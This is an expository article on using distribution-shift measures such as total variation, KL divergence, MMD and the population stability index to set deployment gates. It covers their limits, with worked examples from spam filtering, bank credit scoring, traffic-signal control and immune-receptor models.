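# Using distribution-shift estimates to decide on deployment and to adjust trust in a model's outputs

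## Shift estimates and the two decisions they inform

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Accuracy measured on the test data carries over to new data only to the extent that the two are similar. Operators therefore compute a shift estimate, a number calculated from samples that indicates how large the difference is or how much it changes the model's performance. They use this estimate before release to decide whether to deploy the model, and afterwards to decide how far to trust its outputs as the data continue to change.

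Engineers fit a model to training data, then check it on separate test data for which they know the correct answers, called labels. Deployment data are what the model receives after release. Most have no labels, because the model is generally used to predict answers that aren't yet known. A shift estimate compares the deployment data, or an early sample of them, with reference data, usually a labelled set on which the model performs acceptably.

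### Covariate, label and concept shift

A spam filter will serve as the example. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe one that engineers train on the mail of current users and then hand to a new user. Write x for a message and y for its label, spam or not. The joint probability splits in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

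and the types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a new user of a spam filter subscribes to dozens of newsletters but agrees with everyone else about which messages are spam. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and run at night. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. A spam campaign might raise the share of spam from 50% to 90%, though each spam message looks like last year's spam. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If the user grows tired of the newsletters and now counts them as spam, the right answer for an identical message changes.

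DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a data-checking toolkit, warns that all three types of shift often occur at once. For example, a user who receives more newsletters probably also receives a smaller share of spam. The distinction still matters for monitoring because it determines which changes can be detected without labels. If P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not, the incoming messages look the same as before, and Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that no detector that uses only inputs can identify the change.

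### Five measures of distance

Let P be the distribution of inputs in the reference data and Q their distribution in the new data. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any one set of inputs B:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(B) − Q(B)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no input in common. Kullback-Leibler divergence is an average of log ratios,

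KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions match, depends on which distribution comes first, and is infinite if the new data contain something that had probability zero before. (The population stability index, which banks use, is the sum of the divergences in both orders.) Both measures saturate when the distributions do not overlap, as *DC4L* (2023) notes, so they can give the same value for a small shift and a large one. Neither can be estimated accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions.

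The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic applies to one number per item, say the length of a message. If F(t) is the share of items at or below t, the statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

KS = max |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|.

When the data has many features, engineers can run the test on each one and correct for the number of tests, but they will then miss a change that affects only how the features vary together.

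Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, was made for data of many dimensions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the average values of a function on the two distributions, where the function may be any member of a chosen class of smooth functions. With a kernel k, which scores the similarity of two items, this becomes

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 E[k(u, v)],

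with u and u′ drawn from P, and v and v′ from Q. In words: similarity within the old data, plus similarity within the new, minus twice the similarity across. The value depends on the kernel and has no natural unit, which makes it awkward to set a limit on.

Training a second classifier to tell the two samples apart gives a more readable number. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, pool equal numbers of old and new items, label each with its origin, train the classifier on one part of the pool and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the accuracy stays near one half, with a variance of about 1/(4n) for n held-out items. For n = 1,000, the standard deviation is then 1.6 percentage points, and the accuracy exceeds 52.6% by chance only one time in twenty. The best accuracy any such classifier could reach is ½ + ½ TV(P, Q), where TV is the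 total variation distance.

### Equal distances, opposite effects

None of these numbers is calculated from the mistakes of the model under test. Suppose the reference mail is half personal letters and half newsletters, and the two are easy to tell apart from their text. The filter misclassifies 2% of letters and 18% of newsletters, so its error rate on the reference mail is 10%. It is then deployed for a journalist, whose mail is 70% newsletters, and a pensioner, whose mail is 30% newsletters. If nothing else changes, the error rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 18% = 13.2% for the journalist and 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 18% = 6.8% for the pensioner.

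Yet both inboxes are the same distance from the reference data. In each case, total variation is 0.2, Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.08, and the best classifier for telling old mail from new is 60% accurate. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and MMD are also the same for both inboxes, whatever the feature or kernel, because one shift is the mirror image of the other.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the general formula. Let r(x, y) be the density ratio, meaning how much more common an item is in the new data than in the reference data, and let ℓ be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. Then

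change in error = E[(r − 1) ℓ],

with the average taken over the reference data. For the journalist r is 1.4 on newsletters and 0.6 on letters, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.032, the 3.2 points found above. Items that the model gets right contribute nothing, however much more common they become, whereas a distance counts every item.

The effect also appears in real data. On Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns a high income, Nguyen and colleagues tested a shift that raised accuracy by 9.4 points, and an MMD-based alarm went off every time. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran one image classifier on pictures with different kinds of corruption. Two sets of pictures had almost the same MMD from the training data (87.63 and 88.35), but the classifier's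 accuracy was 66.53% on the first and 47.73% on the second.

However, distance from the training set can track loss of accuracy quite well for some families of shift. *Control+Shift* (2024) reports experiments with generated image shifts in which accuracy fell mostly linearly with that distance. But the slope varied from model to model, so a limit tuned for one model would be wrong for another, even in this favourable case.

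### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The usual theoretical ground for refusing to deploy at a large distance is an inequality that Ben-David and colleagues proved. Let h be the model, H the class of models it comes from (all linear classifiers, say), S the source or old data and T the target or new data. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the error on new data, and ε_S(h) is the error on old data, which can be estimated from labelled test data. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. This distance ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect how often any pair disagrees, and it can be estimated without labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single model in H can achieve. If users agree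 on what counts as spam and H is rich enough, some filter does well for everybody and λ is small.

The proof uses h*, the model that attains λ. The error of h on new data is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old data by at most ½ d(S, T), and their disagreement rate on old data is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these bounds gives the inequality.

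This motivates a deployment gate, a rule fixed in advance that allows or blocks deployment according to a measured number. When test error and λ are both low, a small distance guarantees a low error in use, and the guarantee weakens as the distance grows. However, the inequality doesn't provide a threshold for blocking deployment. It is an upper bound, so a large distance may do no harm, as with the pensioner's inbox. Estimating λ also requires labels from the new data, because λ includes the error on that data. Anyone with enough of those labels could measure the model's error directly, without the bound.

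The distance term is also a problem. Ben-David and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to separate the two samples, which underestimates the distance, but the guarantee requires an upper bound. An estimate from a finite sample also requires a correction, which grows with the flexibility of the class. In their experiments on product reviews, with 1,600 word features and some 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product, the theorem's correction is more than 9, although error cannot exceed 1. They left it out, treated λ as negligible for that task, and presented the resulting curves as an illustration of the bound's shape. Even so, the distance from clothing reviews to book or DVD reviews was by itself well above 1/2, which is the error rate of random guessing.

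*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift, under which the right answer for each input never changes, is not enough to drop λ. In its example, the inputs are finely spaced points on a line. The old data occupy the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the new data occupy the even-numbered points, all with label 1. No point changes its label, so covariate shift holds. The models are simple thresholds, and for that class the distance between the old and new data is as small as the spacing. Yet the best model for the old data is wrong on nearly all the new data. Total variation equals 1 here and would reveal the problem, but it cannot be reliably estimated from samples, and a distance coarse enough to estimate can miss a shift that makes a model fail.

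Later theory leaves much of the difficulty in place. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that earlier definitions of concept shift fail when old and new inputs do not overlap, because "the right answer under the old rule" has no meaning for an input that never occurred. They pair each old input mainly with nearby new ones and compare the labels within pairs, which yields a bound that can be estimated from labeled samples of both the old and new data.

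### What a monitor estimates, and for which decision

A monitor can report one of three quantities: input distance, predicted error or observed error. Input distance can be measured from the first day because it needs neither labels nor the model. Predicted error estimates the model's error on unlabelled data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) describes fitting a regression from distance to accuracy on shifts with known results, then applying it to a new shift. Other methods use the model's stated confidence or how often several models' predictions differ. All these methods assume that the past relation between their signal and accuracy still holds. Under concept shift, or when the model is wrong with high confidence, predicted error can stay low while true error rises. Observed error is the share of wrong answers among items whose labels have arrived. It covers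 every type of shift, but labels cost money and may arrive months late.

Before deployment, the operator must decide whether to release the model, using a small sample from the new setting that may have no labels. The operator could block a sound model and lose its benefits, or release a bad one and expose everyone downstream to its errors. After release, the operator must decide with every batch how much to trust the model, and can respond by degrees. Operators can lower the confidence they attach to outputs, widen the range of answers they report, send doubtful cases to a person, or withdraw the model. They also need to know whether a problem affects a whole batch or only single inputs. DataEval keeps separate tools for the two, since a batch can look normal on average and still contain a handful of items far outside the reference data.

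### False alarms, missed detections and calibration

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the event the monitor guards against has not happened, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of a false alarm. A missed detection is the absence of an alarm when that event has happened. Both definitions depend on stating what the event is. The MMD alarm on Adult Income correctly indicated that the data had changed, but it was a false alarm for harmful shift, which is shift that raises the model's error by more than a stated tolerance. Some newer tests are designed not to raise an alarm for other shifts.

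Sample size affects the two mistakes differently. If a classifier test with a 5% false-alarm rate reaches the full 60% accuracy on the journalist's mail, the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab implies that it would miss the shift 36% of the time with 100 held-out messages and almost never with 1,000. It would flag the pensioner's harmless shift just as reliably. With 100,000 messages, an accuracy of 50.3% is enough for an alarm, though hardly any operator would care about so small a difference, so statistical significance is a poor measure of the size of a shift.

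The word calibration has two senses in this field. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if the filter is calibrated, nine in ten of the messages to which it gives a 90% probability of being spam are spam. Calibrating an alarm means setting its limit so that false alarms occur at the intended rate. One way is to rank the monitor's score on the new batch among its scores on 99 batches of reference data. If nothing has changed, and the order of the batches carries no information (an assumption called exchangeability), the new batch is equally likely to take any of the hundred ranks, so an alarm on the five most extreme ranks has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues use an argument of this kind. The guarantee covers only data that have not changed at all, so it does not limit how often the alarm responds to harmless shifts.

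Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79%. Monitors that test a sliding window of recent data can raise too few alarms, because successive tests share most of their data. Cobb and Van Looveren found that detectors with a conventional limit, meant to cap the false-alarm probability at each step, had false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the cap. Such detectors also miss more shifts than they would if they ran at the false-alarm rate the operator had accepted.

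## Bank credit scoring: fixed limits on the population stability index

Lenders decide many loan applications with a scorecard, a statistical model that gives an applicant points for attributes such as income or time in their current job and adds the points into a credit score. The model is usually a logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability of default. The lender fits the model to a development sample of past customers whose repayment records are known, and later uses this sample as the reference data.

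Banks have to wait a long time to find out whether a scorecard still works on new customers. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that expects 5 defaults among 100 new customers over twelve months and has to wait until the year is over to count them. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, says that a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. Scores are available as soon as customers apply, so banks compare the scores of current applicants with those of the sample used to develop the scorecard. The OCC recommended such comparisons as an early warning, at least quarterly where loan volumes are large.

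### The formula and a worked example

The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts scores into B bands. Let e be a band's share of the development sample (the expected share) and a its share of current applicants (the actual share). Then

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

summed over the bands. No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. Here is an invented example with five bands that each held a fifth of the development sample:

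| Score band | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.007 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.051 | 0.001 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Highest | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.511 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.104 |

Multiplying out the bracket gives Σ a ln(a/e) + Σ e ln(e/a), the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in each direction, so swapping the two samples doesn't change the index.

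Like the distances in the spam example, the index does not depend on whether the shift is for better or worse. If the actual shares were reversed, with 30% of applicants in the highest band and 12% in the lowest, the index would still be 0.104. In either case, the scorecard is still accurate if every band defaults at the rate the bank expected.

The index can also stay at zero while a model gets worse. In an example from the OCC's 1997 bulletin, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for each bad one and now means 30. If the mix of applicants hasn't changed, the index is zero, even though the bank's losses at that score have roughly doubled. Because the index can't detect this kind of change, called concept shift, *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) leaves it to other measures. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*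 (2024), a chapter of a credit-card examination manual whose text dates from 2007, says the index helps measure erosion in a model's predictive power. That overstates what the index does, because the calculation uses no outcomes.

The index also depends on the choice of bands. Du Pisanie and Visagie suppose that ten bands each held 10% of the development sample and that their current shares alternate between 5% and 15%, which gives an index of 0.275. Merging neighbouring bands in pairs leaves five bands that each hold exactly the expected 20%, so the index falls to 0.

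### What 0.10 and 0.25 trigger

Banks customarily keep using a scorecard if its PSI is below 0.10, investigate if it is from 0.10 to 0.25, and may have to rebuild the scorecard if it is higher. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and the limits to an example in E. M. Lewis's 1994 textbook, *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. They note that Lewis did not tie the limits to a defined size of shift or to sampling variation. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observes that banks use the limits without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed detections.

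An investigation usually starts by examining each attribute separately. Slides from an OCC workshop (2006) give the example of the share of income that a borrower spends on debt payments. Borrowers below 5% had fallen from 25.4% of accounts to 7.3%, while those between 12% and 20% had risen from 10.2% to 28.1%. Multiplying each change by the points for that category gives an average loss of 8 points. The OCC calculated that, on a scorecard where 20 points double the odds of repayment, this loss would raise the share of bad accounts from 5% to almost 6.4%.

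Applying the PSI formula to the same figures gives 0.72, nearly three times the upper limit. Accounts with no recorded value for the attribute rose from 0.04% to 3.6% of the total, which adds 0.16 to the index, enough to exceed the lower limit alone. But these accounts score 65 points, close to the development average of 68, so they hardly affect the predicted losses. A data entry fault could produce the same jump.

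The FDIC accepts that a bank with a high index may not need to change anything if the shift is small and probably brief. For a large and lasting shift, it lists narrowing the market to safer customers, buying or building a new scorecard, and moving the cut-off score below which the bank refuses credit. Moving the cut-off is among the most common responses and often the easiest.

A bank can also use the comparison to decide whether to reuse a scorecard on a new population. The OCC's 1997 bulletin accepted such reuse as a temporary measure for banks entering a new market, provided they first analysed how compatible the new population was with the old. They were then to do a fuller analysis, like the one made when the scorecard was introduced, before launch or within about three months. The OCC set no numerical limit for compatibility. A bank that applied the customary limits would reuse the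 scorecard if the index was below 0.10, examine the differences if it was between 0.10 and 0.25, and build a new scorecard if it was higher. Whatever the index, the FDIC advises against using a model developed only for prime borrowers to lend to subprime ones.

The job site Indeed has automated a gate of this kind for its recommendation models, as *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes. Indeed scores 100,000 logged pairs of job and job seeker with a newly trained model and compares the scores with those of the model in use. It repeats this thirty times and uses the mean of a smoothed version of the PSI to help decide whether to promote the new model or drop it. Indeed took its limits from the 90th and 99th percentiles of past values, so they at least reflect how much its own models normally vary.

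### Why a fixed limit has no fixed false-alarm rate

Two samples from one population hardly ever have identical shares in every band, so the index is normally above zero even when nothing has changed. For small differences ln(a/e) is close to (a − e)/e, which makes each term close to (a − e)²/e, the quantity that Pearson's chi-squared test adds up. With N cases in the development sample, M current cases and no shift, this gives

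PSI ≈ (1/N + 1/M) × χ²(B − 1),

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean is (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M) and the variance 2(B − 1)(1/N + 1/M)², results that Chen and colleagues credit to Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo. For ten bands, the approximation gives these figures:

| Cases on each side | Mean PSI with no shift | Chance of passing 0.10 | Chance of passing 0.25 | Limit for 5% false alarms |
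|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 19% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | practically 0 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.0034 |

The size of the development sample matters as much as the size of the current sample. With 200 current cases and a development sample so large that 1/N is negligible, the chance that the index exceeds 0.10 drops from 35% to 1.8%.

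Later work found that the chi-squared approximation is less accurate for small samples. Potgieter and colleagues treated the development shares as fixed and simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes. With 50 borrowers in ten equal bands and no shift, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the datasets, compared with the roughly 19% predicted by the chi-squared formula. Chen and colleagues use critical values based on a normal curve, which adds further error when there are few bands. With ten bands, a limit intended to produce false alarms 5% of the time produces them about 6.7% of the time.

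Potgieter and colleagues cite South African banks that report portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers. In one of their datasets, 50 borrowers fall into five bands as 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14, against an expected 10 in each, and the index is 0.227. Moving one borrower from the first band to the second raises it to 0.310, which changes the response from an investigation to a possible rebuild.

Large portfolios have the opposite problem, because a limit of 0.10 can miss important changes. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated samples of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 customers with no shift, a million times for each size, and the index never reached 0.10. But if one band of ten shrinks from 10% of customers to 5% while another grows from 10% to 15%, the index is only 0.055, which is below the limit at any sample size. With 10,000 customers, 0.055 is over thirty times the value that the index would exceed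 by chance one time in twenty.

Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.10, again using ten bands. The estimate reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 borrowers and in only 0.03% of samples of 500. The second figure is better read as the index working correctly, since the estimate settles near its true value with more data and 0.10 is well below 0.25, although they treat it as a failure to detect the shift. The bank has missed something only if a shift of that size should make it stop using the scorecard.

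A limit that shrinks as the sample grows would hold the false-alarm rate steady, but in a large portfolio it would also flag trivial changes. Potgieter and colleagues try to avoid both faults by testing whether any band's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ. Their statistic is Σ (a − e)²/e, with one limit for closer monitoring and a higher one for rebuilding. The idea is sound, but the δ they recommend is a multiple of the sampling error, so it also shrinks as the portfolio grows. For 10,000 customers in 20 equal bands, it allows a band of 500 to change by only about 15 customers. On one set of counts from a South African lender, the statistic exceeded the rebuilding limit when the PSI was 0.0045. With slightly different settings, the same counts exceeded only the monitoring limit. A bank could instead choose δ from the extra losses it is willing to bear, using the paper's formula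 that the portfolio's default probability can change by at most δ times the sum of the bands' default probabilities.

### Forty features at once

Banks have good reason to check individual attributes as well as the total score. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that one attribute may move applicants towards lower risk while another moves them towards higher risk, leaving the average predicted default rate unchanged. The OCC's workshop slides recommend using several statistical tests together because no single test is powerful and robust enough.

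Testing many features at once increases the number of false alarms, just as repeating a test daily does. Suppose a lender checks 40 independent features, each with a limit set for a 5% false-alarm rate. When nothing has changed, it can expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a round, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. With monthly rounds, it can expect 24 false alarms a year. Real features are seldom independent. Income and credit limit, for example, tend to move together. The average is still two false alarms a round, but they cluster, so more rounds have none and others have several.

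The customary limits can still produce many false alarms when samples are small. With ten bands and 200 cases in each sample, an average of 14 out of 40 unchanged features would exceed 0.10, while with 10,000 cases in each, practically none would. Running each of the 40 tests at a significance level of 0.125%, which is 5% divided by 40, keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5%, but each test then misses more real shifts. This correction covers only one round, so a monitor that runs indefinitely needs a test designed for continuous checking.

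Even if an alarm remains after such a correction, the shift behind it may be harmless. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two years as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks every potential customer's credit record for a mailing campaign. Each of them now has an extra enquiry on file, so the distribution of enquiries shifts sharply although nobody has become a worse risk.

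### US guidance since April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance on model risk. It describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in products, clients, data relevance, market conditions or other factors. When performance deteriorates, a bank may adjust the model's output, recalibrate the model or redevelop it, according to its own policy. Before using a model beyond its original application, the bank should consider additional analysis of the new use and review its existing controls.

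The guidance sets no PSI limit and prescribes no other test of population stability. How often a bank monitors a model depends on the model's nature and importance and on the data available. The supervisors expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, says that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

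The same bulletin rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, including its advice on quarterly reports and on checking a new market within three months. National banks now have more freedom to choose their checks, and examiners have less specific guidance to cite when a bank chooses badly.

### The case for simple limits

A fixed limit on the PSI has practical advantages that its statistical critics tend not to mention. The calculation needs only a count of applicants in each band, so a bank can run it years before the defaults are known. An auditor can repeat it from two columns of figures. The FDIC expects a bank's management to be able to explain the tests it uses, and a limit of 0.10 is easy to explain. By contrast, the procedure of Potgieter and colleagues has four settings to choose, and they advise banks to fix some of them across all portfolios so that nobody can choose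 settings to get the result they want.

Simple limits also let a bank compare portfolios and years, provided that the bands and sample sizes are similar. In a portfolio of tens of thousands, sampling noise is negligible, so the limit becomes a threshold on the size of the shift, which is closer to what a manager needs than a p-value. Du Pisanie and colleagues say that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but concede that p-values are too when samples are very large.

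Using data from Indeed, Chen and colleagues compared eight pairs of successive model versions, four from the usual training procedure and four from one designed to be more stable. The change was significant for all eight pairs under a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The PSI ranged from 0.023 to 0.085, so the customary limit of 0.10 would have passed them all, including the usual versions, whose average predictions had visibly spiked and dropped. The significance test was too strict to separate the two groups, and the PSI limit was too lenient. A lower limit might have worked better, but to choose one, an operator needs to know how much performance falls at each PSI value.

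## Traffic signal control: setting a limit from simulated performance

To learn how much accuracy a scorecard loses at each PSI value, a bank would need many shifted groups of customers whose repayments it already knew. Traffic engineers can generate comparable data in a simulator. They create whatever traffic they want, run a signal controller on it and record how long the vehicles take to get through. Before installing the controller, they can plot its performance against how far the traffic has shifted and use the plot to set a limit.

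### Learned controllers and the simulator

US engineers sort the traffic at a four-way intersection into eight phases, such as the eastbound left turn, and a controller decides which compatible pair of phases gets a green light. The simplest controllers follow a timetable. Actuated controllers, the current standard, use fixed rules to lengthen or shorten a green light when detectors register vehicles. Learned controllers are neural networks trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, which scores the network's decisions with a reward, such as a point for each vehicle that crosses, and gradually adjusts the network to increase that reward.

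A learned controller may do badly on traffic unlike its training traffic. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller trained where most vehicles travel north-south and installed where the busiest direction is east-west. The change in queue lengths is a covariate shift. There can also be concept shift, because the same queue may now be followed by different arrivals, which changes the best light for the same observation.

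Researchers often use SUMO, a simulator that moves each vehicle separately and reads departure times and routes from a file. They can edit that file to change the pattern of traffic while keeping its volume fixed, or the reverse.

### One intersection in Utah

Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a controller for an intersection in Orem, Utah, using sensor counts from 7 to 8 on a Tuesday morning, when 3,978 vehicles passed. They describe each hour by the share of vehicles in each of the eight phases, and measure the distance between hours A and B as

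D = max |p_A(i) − p_B(i)|,

the largest change in any one phase's share. They call this the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, but the usual statistic compares cumulative shares. Their version suits phases better, since phases have no natural order and a cumulative curve would depend on how engineers had numbered them.

In the first experiment, they tested the controller on four hours of the same day. Throughput is the fraction of the hour's vehicles that got across, and travel time includes any wait to enter the road.

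| Hour | Distance | Throughput | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 0.98 | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 s |

Performance falls as distance grows, but travel times in the two afternoon hours differ by a factor of two even though the hours are almost equally distant. The hours also differ in total volume, which D does not measure.

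The second experiment varied pattern and volume separately. With volume fixed, throughput fell as D grew. With the pattern fixed and volume ranging from 2,000 to 7,000 vehicles, throughput was best at about 4,000, the training volume, and worse on either side. More vehicles cause delays under any controller, but congestion can't explain the decline at lower volumes, so the controller was probably poorly adapted to light traffic. D was zero in all the fixed-pattern runs, so a gate based on D would have passed every one.

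Other controllers tolerate changes in traffic volume better, at least over a narrow range. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller kept average delay about 39% lower than a timetable did when demand fell by 15%, and about 44% lower when demand rose by 15%.

In the third experiment, Tonguz and Taschin combined seven patterns with thirteen volumes into 91 scenarios. On average, each increase of 0.02 in D reduced throughput by 3.7% and lengthened travel time by 42%. Each additional 500 vehicles reduced throughput by 4.3% and lengthened travel time by 76%. Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using the controller at D = 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles (1.42² ≈ 2).

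If the same slope applies to the 5–6 pm hour, the change in pattern explains only about 13 of the 32 percentage points of lost throughput. A department would therefore also need a limit on volume, or a fit that includes both variables. It should also check the scale of D before adopting 0.04. The description of the third experiment gives distances up to 0.6, where a loss of 3.7% per 0.02 would exceed 100%. An appendix shows distances only up to 0.12, which implies a more plausible maximum loss of 22%.

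### Counting mismatched five-minute intervals

Hourly totals conceal short surges. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, therefore count the vehicles making each movement in every five-minute interval. They compare the counts using the GEH statistic, with which traffic engineers check simulated flows against observed ones:

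GEH = √[2(A − B)² / (A + B)],

where A and B are flows in vehicles per hour and a value below 5 is acceptable. The distance between two scenarios is the number of intervals, over all movements, in which the statistic exceeds 5.

They generated 20 scenarios of 4,000 vehicles each, from balanced to highly skewed. For each scenario, they trained one learned controller, using a design called FRAP++, and tuned one actuated controller. They tested each controller on all 20 scenarios, which gave 400 runs per type. For each controller, they then fitted a line of travel time against distance and calculated the line's R², the share of the variation in travel time that it accounts for.

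Travel time rose with distance for both learned and actuated controllers. Most fits were significant at the 5% level, and R² was generally higher for the learned controllers. When Taschin and Tonguz used Kullback-Leibler divergence on hourly volumes instead, R² was much lower and most fits were not significant. They plot R² for each controller but give no average for either type. Significance is a weak requirement here, because a line fitted to 20 points reaches the 5% level at an R² of about 0.20, which leaves four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

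The distance can also miss large changes in traffic. The published formula uses raw vehicle counts, which average about 28 per movement in each interval, without converting them to hourly flows. A movement whose traffic doubled from 28 to 56 vehicles would therefore count as unchanged. Even with a corrected scale, the distance does not reflect how far an interval exceeds the threshold, a limitation that Taschin and Tonguz acknowledge.

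### From a fitted line to a limit

To set a limit, an operator first simulates the shifts it expects, such as a school holiday, a closed lane or a new shopping centre, each at several strengths, and runs the model on all of them. The operator then fits a curve of performance against distance from the training data. It should measure performance relative to a sensible alternative, such as the actuated controller already in place, because some traffic is hard for every controller.

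Next, the operator chooses the largest tolerable drop in relative performance, t. If relative performance is 1 − sD, the drop reaches t at D = t/s. In a hypothetical case where s = 0.8 and the operator tolerates a 10% drop, the limit on D is 0.10/0.8 = 0.125.

This limit assumes that every scenario lies exactly on the line. To allow for prediction error, the operator leaves out one scenario at a time, fits the line to the others and records how far the prediction misses. With an allowance of e, the limit becomes

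D = (t − e)/s.

If e is 0.05 in the invented example, the limit halves to 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. The lower limit is safer, but it also blocks some deployments the operator would accept, such as one at D = 0.10, where the expected drop is 8%. If e is as large as t, the gate blocks every shift, and the operator needs a better predictor.

As with the PSI, sampling error alone can put the measured distance over the limit. With eight equally busy phases and no shift, the largest change in any phase's share would exceed 0.0625 in more than 40% of samples of 100 vehicles, and in almost no samples of 4,000. The operator therefore has to set a minimum sample size along with the limit.

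### A curve fitted to immune-receptor data

The same method can work without a simulator if enough labelled datasets exist. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that predict whether an immune receptor, a protein the body uses to recognise viruses and tumours, will bind to a given target. They measured how far each new receptor-target pair was from its nearest neighbours in the training data, grouped the pairs by distance and calculated performance in each group. In cross-validation, average precision fell with distance for all ten models, with absolute correlations between 0.80 and 0.92.

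Performance declined approximately exponentially, so they fitted a curve of the form a e^(−bD) + c, with corrections for differences between datasets. Ignoring those corrections, an operator who needs performance of at least m, with an error allowance of e, can invert the curve to get

D = (1/b) ln[a / (m + e − c)],

provided that m + e is above c, the level at which the curve flattens out.

The full method predicted performance with a mean absolute error of 0.008 when the T-cell models were tested on held-out parts of their own data, and 0.070 when the B-cell models were tested on separate datasets. The second setting is closer to deployment, so 0.070 is the more relevant error for a gate, but an allowance of 0.070 may still be too small. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a model exactly at the resulting limit would fall below the required performance about one time in five.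 An allowance based on the 95th percentile of past errors would be safer.

### Distances that miss what matters

How well the distance predicts performance depends on the features used to compute it. For the T-cell models, Zheng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.87 when they compared the target and both receptor chains, but 0.43 when they compared one receptor chain alone. A model can fail on a novel target even if the receptor resembles those it was trained on. In the traffic experiments, the shares of the phases likewise left out traffic volume, and the hourly counts left out surges.

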